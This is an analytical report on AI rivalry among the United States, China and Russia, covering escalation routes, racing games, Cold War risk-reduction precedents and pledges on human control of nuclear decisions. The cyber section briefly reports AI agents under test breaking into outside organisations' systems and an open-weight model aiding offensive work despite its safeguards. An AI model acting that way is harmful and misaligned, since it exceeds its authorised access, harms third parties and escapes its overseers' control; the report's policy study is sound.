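# Containing risk in the AI competition between the United States, China and Russia: top-down and bottom-up tools

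## How AI rivalry could lead to a crisis, and two ways to manage the risk

The United States, China and Russia are competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and put it to military use. Private companies do most of the development, and specialists call the most capable current general-purpose systems frontier models. The same three states hold the world's largest nuclear arsenals and are at odds over Taiwan and Ukraine. An AI failure, or fear of what a rival's AI can do, could set off a crisis between them or speed up one that began for other reasons. Tools to reduce this danger include leaders' pledges, emergency lines of contact, common rules, unofficial talks between experts, shared safety tests and coercion. All of them aim to limit escalation, a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope. Some start with leaders and a general commitment, others with practitioners and a specific failure.

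### What each state brings to the competition

Every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability. The American lead in computing power is even larger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what Chinese firms rent abroad. American firms also design the chips that both sides most want, and Washington restricts their sale to China.

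How far China trails the United States in AI depends on how the gap is measured. The lag in time looks stable. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. But the gap in test scores has almost gone. Stanford University's AI Index described it as effectively closed, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who found a gap of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

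These findings conflict less than they seem to. The October figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test, and scores that high leave little room for a lead to show. On a harder composite index, the best American model scored 65 in late November 2026 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, although the index had just changed its method. The fairest estimate of the American lead is probably six to nine months. Release dates may understate that lead, since American laboratories often keep their strongest models in-house for months.

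The gap is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. IFP estimates that, on past trends, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories make up about half of that through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Several of those laboratories deny relying on distillation. If the estimate is roughly right, part of China's position depends on American progress, which affects who would lose by slowing down.

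Russia has no frontier AI developer, but it matters in this competition because its nuclear arsenal is on the scale of the American one and its forces in Ukraine use drones with AI-assisted navigation and targeting. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how China's build-up has turned a nuclear order once dominated by the United States and Russia into a less stable three-way contest. Russia is therefore one of the two or three countries where an AI error would do the most harm, even though it is weak in AI research.

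### Routes from AI to a crisis

*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), an earlier study from the same think tank, CNAS, lists five ways military AI could raise the risk of war between the United States and China. First, many small improvements could add up to a Chinese military edge. Second, AI could distort leaders' decisions and the information behind them. The other three involve uncrewed autonomous systems, intelligence and surveillance, and the command and communication links commanders use to direct their forces.

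Later work has widened the list. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony partly adapted from the 2023 study, listed nuclear weapons separately. The 2025 study added Russia. Another 2025 report, *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), adds catastrophic risks, state power and bioethics to the stakes. By 2026 much of the worry had moved from weapons to commercial models, including agents that act on computer networks and models that anyone can download, and to the prospect that one state pulls decisively ahead.

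The most familiar route to a crisis is faster military decisions. If one side's software cuts the time between spotting a ship and firing on it from an hour to a few minutes, the other side has only minutes to judge whether an approaching aircraft is on patrol or attacking. It might then automate part of its own response, which might lead the first side to speed up again. Eventually, a collision or a stray shot could lead to several exchanges of fire before any political leader hears of it, even if no system malfunctions. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) notes that Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar". Both sides fear this kind of escalation. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles and found many defence experts worried about rapid and uncontrollable escalation,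 up to the nuclear level.

Speed is most dangerous when a state fears losing its forces or its ability to command them. AI can help an attacker disrupt command links. It might one day also analyse sensor data well enough to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, which are hard to destroy only because they are hard to find. A government that expects to lose its missiles or communications in the first hour of a war has a reason to act before then, a pressure Stokes calls "use or lose". In 2024 he described tracking these launchers and submarines as still theoretical, but he suggests that Chinese concern about it may already be one reason for Beijing's nuclear expansion.

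AI systems can also give wrong advice when leaders have plenty of time to decide. Machine-learning systems need many examples, and no military has recordings of a nuclear missile attack to train on. Because attacks are so rare, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a hypothetical system might detect 99% of real attacks and wrongly flag one in a thousand harmless events. If one event in a million is an attack, the system will produce about a thousand false alarms for every true one. An officer who has heard that it is "99% accurate" may treat its alarm as near proof of an attack when the alarm is almost certainly false. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) adds that an adversary or a third party could deliberately corrupt the data or feed leaders forged video during a crisis. According to the 2025 CNAS study, the level of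 nuclear risk in such cases depends on the role that humans keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

Stokes distinguishes several kinds of escalation involving autonomous drones and vessels. Escalation is deliberate if leaders send a drone where they would not have risked a pilot, inadvertent if the drone crosses a line that its owner did not know the rival had drawn, and accidental if the machine malfunctions. The rival has trouble telling these apart. A naval officer can adapt an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war" to what he sees, while an autonomous boat follows its programming even when the result is absurd. The rival's commander sees a boat that does not give way and may conclude that the capital ordered this. According to the 2021 CNAS paper, drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents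 in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

In 2021, CNAS thought that talk of an arms race was overblown and that military spending on AI was modest. In 2024, Stokes saw no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in China's lethal weapons, and he expected Chinese leaders to keep AI away from strategic decisions because they insist on political control. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, wrote in June 2026 that both countries had widely integrated AI into weapons and support systems at the tactical level. The earlier assessments still hold better for nuclear decisions than for drones and intelligence work.

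Cyberattacks by AI agents barely fit the 2023 list. An agent is a model that carries out a chain of actions on a computer with little supervision, and in 2026 agents that American companies were testing broke into outside organisations' systems. If such an agent entered a network that a rival's armed forces also use, the defenders could not quickly establish whether a government had ordered the intrusion, criminals had, or a company had lost control of a test. If the network carried both ordinary military traffic and nuclear warnings, the intrusion might look like preparation for a first strike. The accused government might not know who was responsible either, so even an honest denial would carry little weight.

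Non-state groups could cause the same confusion, deliberately or through indifference. They do not need to build a model, because many developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have lagged behind the best closed models by only about four months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that this Chinese model, then due for open release, performed well below the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. But it helped with offensive work when asked, and its safeguards did not stop it, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The lag gives defenders a few months to repair weaknesses, but it does not stop private groups from getting the capability. If one of them attacked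 a power grid during a standoff over Taiwan, the victim could blame the wrong party.

The last route to a crisis could begin without an accident or attack, if one government comes to believe that its rival is months away from AI that would bring a decisive advantage, such as the ability to disable the other side's nuclear forces or penetrate all its networks. Waiting would then seem more dangerous than acting, so the government may drop safety tests to catch up, sabotage the rival's project, or threaten force while threats still work. It would have to decide on poor evidence, because software is harder to count than missiles and a laboratory may use its strongest models internally long before announcing them.

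Better measurement might not calm this fear. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and no one had a clear answer. Tests showed Chinese models behind throughout the preceding year, but the belief that China was about to win persisted because of its electricity supply, engineers and government plans. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, drew the usual conclusion from this gap, that the United States must hurry. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, quotes him as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts".

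### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. A simple game shows how two governments can remain in this cycle even though both would rather stop. Each government chooses either restraint, such as fully testing every military AI system before fielding it, or racing, which means fielding systems early. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The first result depends only on the ranking of the numbers.

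| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China shows restraint, Washington gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If China races, Washington gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Racing is therefore better for Washington whatever Beijing does, and the same is true for Beijing. Both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not help, because each side gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

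If each government fears untested AI so much that mutual restraint is its best outcome, the top two values switch places. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 to each, and racing against a restrained rival only 3. The best response to restraint becomes restraint, while the best response to racing is still racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. With the original values, racing is worth 1 more than restraint at every value of *p*.

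The two games therefore call for different tools. Confidence-building measures, such as notification, transparency or direct contact, lower the chance of conflict through misunderstanding. They work by raising *p*, so they can change the outcome of the second game but not the first. The first game requires a change in the payoffs. If inspectors detect racing with probability *q* and detection brings a penalty of *c*, racing against a restrained rival yields 4 − *qc*, which falls below 3 once *qc* exceeds 1.

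Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile in the first game. Suppose one act of racing ends restraint for good, and each state values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. Continued restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) to a state, while breaking it now is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so a state does at least as well by continuing restraint when *d* is at least one half. But this only holds if there is a next round. A government that expects one decisive winner has little reason to protect future cooperation, which is why the fear of a sudden lead does more damage than ordinary competition in drones or missiles.

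Qi thinks Washington and Beijing face something worse than a simple security dilemma, because each hopes to use AI to change the status quo in its own favour, not merely preserve it, and they may "win the race but lose security". In the table's terms, he believes that the payoff of 4 for racing alone is real. ChinaTalk's analysis, by contrast, casts doubt on the payoff for holding back alone. If Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the 1 that Washington expects is too low. The table also treats each state as a single decision-maker and leaves out Russia, which could gain from unsafe military AI whatever the other two agree. It helps explain why good intentions may not be enough, but it cannot predict what either government will do.

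The 2021 CNAS paper identifies the form of racing most directly linked to accidents, in which each side cuts its testing short because it fears the other will deploy first. The danger can grow even if neither side spends more.

### Top-down and bottom-up

In top-down risk management, leaders or governments start by agreeing on a general limit or commitment, then leave officials and engineers to work out how to apply it. In bottom-up risk management, practitioners start with specific failures and deal with them through procedures, tests or standards that governments may later adopt.

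An AI system might support early warning of missile attack by sorting satellite and radar signals. Under the top-down approach, two presidents agree that a human must make every decision to use nuclear weapons. Their defence ministries then have to turn that pledge into requirements. They must decide whether the system may rank possible responses or only classify signals, whether a separate sensor must confirm an alarm, and how many minutes the duty officer must have. The pledge covers systems that nobody has built yet, and it has more authority than an engineer could give it. But a president who ordered a launch because of a false alarm would still have kept the pledge. Qi similarly writes that AI is embedded at many places in the chain of people and machines, so control of "the button" solves only part of the problem.

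In the bottom-up approach, engineers discover that at certain angles the system classifies sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust. They add such cases to its tests, require confirmation from ground radar, and write a drill for officers to follow when the sensors disagree. Other units copy the drill, and eventually a ministry makes it compulsory. Two rival states might compare drills without revealing their software. These measures address the false alarm itself, which the presidents' pledge did not. But they address only failures that someone has found or imagined, and the engineers cannot stop a future government from connecting the warning system directly to the missiles.

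Many tools mix top-down and bottom-up elements. Governments can take the initiative and still start from a particular failure. Qi proposes an official channel between China and the United States with the deliberately narrow task of establishing whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading, leaving blame for later. Leaders would have to authorise the channel, but its contents would come from people who handle incidents, in a short template giving the time, the sector affected, the confidence in any attribution, signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the damage. Conversely, scientists with no official mandate sometimes propose an overall limit and try to persuade governments to adopt it.

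## Cold War precedents: the hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and shared weapon locks

Many proposals for AI crisis tools copy measures that the United States and the Soviet Union took during the Cold War. The three most often copied are a direct line between leaders, rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, and nuclear weapon locks, which the Americans were willing to explain to the Soviets. The United States and China have already tried the first two, with weaker results.

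### A direct line between leaders

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). At one point Kennedy's advisers held two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted.

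The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Both governments included versions of it in their draft disarmament treaties in 1962, but the Soviet version was part of a package that Moscow would not split. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* recounts that Washington offered the link as a stand-alone measure after the crisis. Moscow accepted in April 1963, the two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

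The hotline was a teletype, a machine that prints typed messages, rather than the red telephone many people imagine. Simon and Simon explain that a voice call could have led to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations, while text gave each leader time to think. The messages travelled over a wire circuit, with a radio circuit in reserve. Each government had to keep its own end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The American proposal reserved the line for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation, but deliberately left open which events would justify a message.

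The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* dates the first substantive hotline message to 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Over six days President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages. The line was most useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack before the Soviets could misread American movements in the area, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt.

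Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson ordered American warships towards the Syrian coast, but his written replies contained no counter-threat and assured Moscow that Israel was about to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Later presidents also used it to apply pressure. Nixon's White House sent a message in 1971 to press Moscow over the India-Pakistan war, and Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

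Leaders could also communicate over the hotline faster than the rest of the government could act. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had orders to sound out an American official on how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but their lunch took place too late to affect either leader's decisions. Neither side used the hotline during the three weeks of rising tension before the war. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of use during the whole Cold War and judge the line a poor channel for negotiation.

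The hotline was almost entirely top-down. It carried the leaders' authority but came with no shared procedure for deciding what had happened. Officials later added parts of one. A 1971 agreement specified some of the events that called for a message, and in 1988 the two governments opened centres for routine notifications, which the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* distinguishes from the leaders' line. Working-level links can be used far more often. Miller cites press reports that American and Russian air operations centres used their Syria line as often as ten or twelve times a day.

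### Rules for ships and aircraft

Early Cold War encounters between the American and Soviet militaries were often deadly. Air clashes between 1945 and 1960 killed more than 100 aviators from the two countries, according to the naval historian David Winkler, quoted in the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018). By the late 1960s there were dangerous encounters at sea too. Warships bumped each other, aircraft flew close to enemy ships, and crews rehearsed attacks on ships whose own crews could not tell whether the attack was real.

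Washington proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968, and Moscow agreed more than two years later. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the fact that the talks were practical and drew little political attention. The American navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during a summit between Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

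According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when spying on each other. It banned mock attacks, aerobatics over ships and shining lights at a ship's bridge. Crews had to use recognised international signals when manoeuvring close together. For example, an aircraft carrier usually has to hold a steady course into the wind to launch its planes. If it signals this, the crew of a destroyer shadowing it knows why the carrier will not turn. The negotiators chose general rules of conduct over fixed minimum distances, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes. The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

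The agreement also required each navy to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, report incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and meet the other once a year to review what had gone wrong. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to cover civilian ships.

These meetings continued through the worst years of the relationship. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy considered postponing that year's review but did not get the Pentagon approval he needed. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a Pentagon lawyer won the argument by warning that Moscow might call a delay a breach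 and demand a new negotiation, and by pointing out that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped most of the social programme.

The reviews led both navies to change their behaviour. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Because they met every year, each navy had future cooperation to protect, which is the condition for restraint in the repeated game described in the previous section. One American delegate, quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), thought the Soviet navy also valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

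The evidence that incidents became rarer is weaker than the agreement's reputation suggests. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but he gave no count and had reason to praise a navy success. Winkler's history of these encounters lists over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018). Ships bumped each other again in the Black Sea in 1988. Better relations in the 1970s may also explain part of any fall. The testimony that complaints led to corrections is more convincing than the claim about totals because it is more specific. The U.S. and Russian navies still held their annual review in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea (U.S. Navy, 2018).

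The Incidents at Sea Agreement was bottom-up risk management that needed political permission. Naval officers knew which manoeuvres were dangerous and wrote rules about them. But they could not open talks, sign an agreement or even postpone a meeting on their own authority, and in 1980 civilians kept the process going.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. A higher authority holds the code, away from the unit that guards the weapon. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Around 1960 the United States had nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them mounted on allied aircraft, with few American guards to stop an officer, an ally or a thief from using one. Weapons engineers developed the lock to address this weakness, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered it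 installed on the weapons in Europe.

In December 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar. According to CSET, the United States offered to share the technology. Soviet engineers developed their own locks, but it is unclear from the public record how much American advice contributed.

Washington had good reason to help Moscow with weapon locks. A lock on a Soviet weapon protects Americans from a rogue Soviet officer whether or not American weapons have locks too. Helping a rival can therefore benefit a country even if the rival gives nothing in return, unlike restraint in the racing game. Explaining how a lock works also doesn't reveal the codes or the design of the warhead. This technical work came before a general commitment in 1971, when each government promised to maintain its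 own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use.

Sharing AI safety methods would follow the same logic, but CSET points out that a method that makes an AI system more reliable may also let a rival deploy it sooner and use it more effectively. A lock is an easier case because it mainly restricts use, although a government with locked weapons may feel safer spreading them among more units. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that governments build and guard nuclear weapons themselves, while private companies have a much larger part in AI safety. No president has as much control over every copy of an AI model as Kennedy had over the weapons in Europe, all of which he could order to be fitted with locks.

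Locks also do not prevent the most worrying kind of nuclear mistake, in which a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch. They stop people who lack authority to use a weapon, but a president has both the authority and the codes.

### Why the precedents worked less well with China

China and the United States agreed on a leaders' hotline in 1998, almost three decades after American officials first suggested one. In January of that year their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings on safety at sea but, unlike the 1972 accord, contained no detailed rules of conduct. A 2014 memorandum added such rules for encounters at sea, and a 2015 annex covered encounters in the air. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls these understandings ambiguous and voluntary. Dangerous encounters continued,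 and in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

China has also failed to take American calls during crises. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. American officials tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts, who did not answer. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

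The equipment worked in both cases, but Chinese officers may have had no authority to speak until the party leadership settled on a position. Silence is also a way of showing displeasure. Soviet decisions were slow and collective too, but Moscow wanted the line to work. In 1967 the leadership agreed on one message during the night and sent it ten hours later. Neither the collision nor the balloon threatened immediate war, so the two cases do not prove that Beijing would ignore a call in a nuclear crisis. But they suggest that a new line, including the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026, needs a named official with standing permission to answer.

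Beijing has also withheld military talks in protest. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime safety meetings over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In 1980, by contrast, the Pentagon decided that a political quarrel was a reason to hold the Incidents at Sea meeting with the Soviet Union.

The disagreement over surveillance is more fundamental than the missed calls. American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence close to China's coast, while China has a much smaller presence near the American mainland. Chinese officials argue that safety rules would make these patrols routine and remove a risk that might otherwise deter the Americans. They compare such rules to a seat belt for a driver who ought to slow down. Beijing also claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to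 200 nautical miles from its coast.

The United States replies that international law allows these operations, that they will continue with or without an agreement, and that a collision endangers Chinese crews too. The 1972 accord supports part of this reply, since it regulated surveillance ships without settling whether they were welcome. But the Soviet and American fleets shadowed each other across the world, so the accord protected both sides' spying. The Chinese objection will probably weaken as China's navy operates farther from home, because its own ships will need the same protection.

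Some Americans also oppose a new agreement, including Pedrozo (2012), who had been a legal adviser in investigations under the 1998 agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that Chinese harassment comes from law-enforcement vessels, cargo ships and fishing trawlers, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Similarly, an AI agreement limited to armed forces would not cover an incident caused by a company's software agent.

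### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In their 2021 CNAS paper on AI and stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 accord. States would agree on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near another country's forces. They would share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult through military channels, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement would have to be in writing but need not be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre also consider visible or electronic markings that show a machine's level of autonomy, and areas that autonomous systems may not enter. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, cited the 1972 accord when he called for confidence-building measures between the Chinese and US militaries, including on AI.

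Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that would hurt any state that broke them. If every government announced that its drones would fire only when fired upon, none would have a reason to shoot first. They warn that such restraint can collapse when a weapon works better without it. In the First World War, submarines that surfaced to follow the old rules on capturing merchant ships exposed themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

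Errors could undermine even a "shoot second" rule. Suppose that each time two drones meet, there is a probability *e* that one mistakes a harmless act for an attack and fires. Over *n* independent encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in 10,000 and the two sides' drones meet 5,000 times, that chance is about 39%, even if both governments keep to the rule.

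Signalling is harder for autonomous systems than for crewed ships and aircraft. Another captain can see a ship's course and knows roughly how fast it can turn. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles beneath it. But nothing on the outside of a drone reveals its program, which an update can change without altering the drone's appearance. A painted mark or radio signal could describe the software, but a state could fake it. Even an accurate mark could mislead, because "autonomous" covers many modes of operation and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

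They propose regulating behaviour that outsiders can observe. A rival can measure how close a drone boat comes without reading its code. This makes violations easier to detect, but even many safe encounters do not show what the boat will do in a situation its designers never considered.

The rules would also need more precise wording. The 1972 agreement required pilots to use the "greatest caution and prudence", which a person can interpret on the spot. Programmers would have to turn that phrase into distances, speeds and exceptions. This would reopen the question of fixed distances, which the original negotiators left aside. Correcting a fault might be easier than it was with human crews. After a complaint at an annual review, a navy could change the software on every boat at once, although its rival could judge the correction only from how the boats behaved at sea.

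## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

Pledges on human control of AI are top-down and state only a general principle, unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave captains specific rules. The United States and China have put one such pledge, about nuclear weapons, in writing. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary reported a second, broader pledge, which neither government has published.

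### From three allies to Lima

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The text does not mention AI, but it applies to any machine that might take a person's place. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order back to the warnings and assessments that come before it. They also committed to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis.

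This commitment was easy to make. The three allies described it as long-standing policy and offered no way to check it. China was not a party, and there was little chance that Moscow would join because the allies condemned Russia's "reckless nuclear actions" in the same document.

Getting China to agree to anything similar took more than two years. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and authorised talks on the dangers of AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

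Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought that losing control of AI seemed a rather abstract worry to them, because China was concentrating on practical uses. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese experts were so unaware of the risks, since they follow American AI closely. The two views are compatible, because a Chinese official could believe that runaway AI was possible and still suspect that the talks were meant to preserve an American lead. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results, but that the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work.

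On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's account of the meeting contained the same commitment. The two leaders also called for the "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, a phrase that does not rule out any particular weapon.

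By Sullivan's account, the sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would argue for letting a machine start a nuclear war. Chinese officials distrusted American risk-reduction proposals in general. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would publicly separate China's position somewhat from Russia's.

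In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk that either country would hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he called the statement's principle a place to start. He also said that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would carry the agreement forward.

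The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but some accounts describe it more broadly. The Los Angeles Times, for example, described it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control includes all the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or prevents nuclear use.

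### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Mint describes as the lead American official on relations with China, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on something wider than the Lima statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as first saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

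These are three different commitments. The first covers every military decision an AI system makes, down to a drone's choice of route. The second covers only major actions, but it forbids autonomy throughout them. The third requires a person when a major operation begins but leaves open what the software may do afterwards, so a commander could approve an operation on Monday and let software pick targets until Friday. The only text available is a television interview, so it may be unfair to read the wording this closely.

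China's account contains none of the three. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He does not mention military decisions. The report presents this as Xi's own remark, although it lists a plan of action for the overall relationship as something the two sides agreed. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese, by Yang Yijun and Wang Pan (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It does not mention military AI either.

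Trump's descriptions were vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi favoured at least some minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01. At the White House the next day, he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding on military AI. However, the declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the same day repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China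 visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

| | Three-power paper, 2022 | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States** | United States, Britain, France | United States, China | United States, China |
| **Decision covered** | Use of nuclear weapons | Use of nuclear weapons | "Major military actions" |
| **Covers the information behind the decision** | Yes | No | Unclear |
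| **Promises leaders time to decide** | Yes, in a separate clause | No | No |
| **Where the words appear** | A published paper | Both governments' accounts of the meeting | Bessent's interview |

The public evidence does not show whether Xi agreed in the room and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent turned a general remark about human control into a specific military promise. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Bessent sitting beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so he was well placed to know, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the trip's major achievements. In either case the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, because a Chinese general who wanted a more autonomous weapon would find no published Chinese text against it.

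### What a human decision leaves open

The Lima statement covers only the last step in a decision to use nuclear weapons, the president's choice, but the process begins long before a president hears of it. Satellites pick up heat from a possible launch, and software flags it or discards it as noise. Analysts compare the alarm with other intelligence, which a language model may have summarised from thousands of intercepted messages. Staff officers then prepare options, perhaps with a program that ranks targets by expected damage. If that program narrows 50 options to three, the president can choose freely only among those three.

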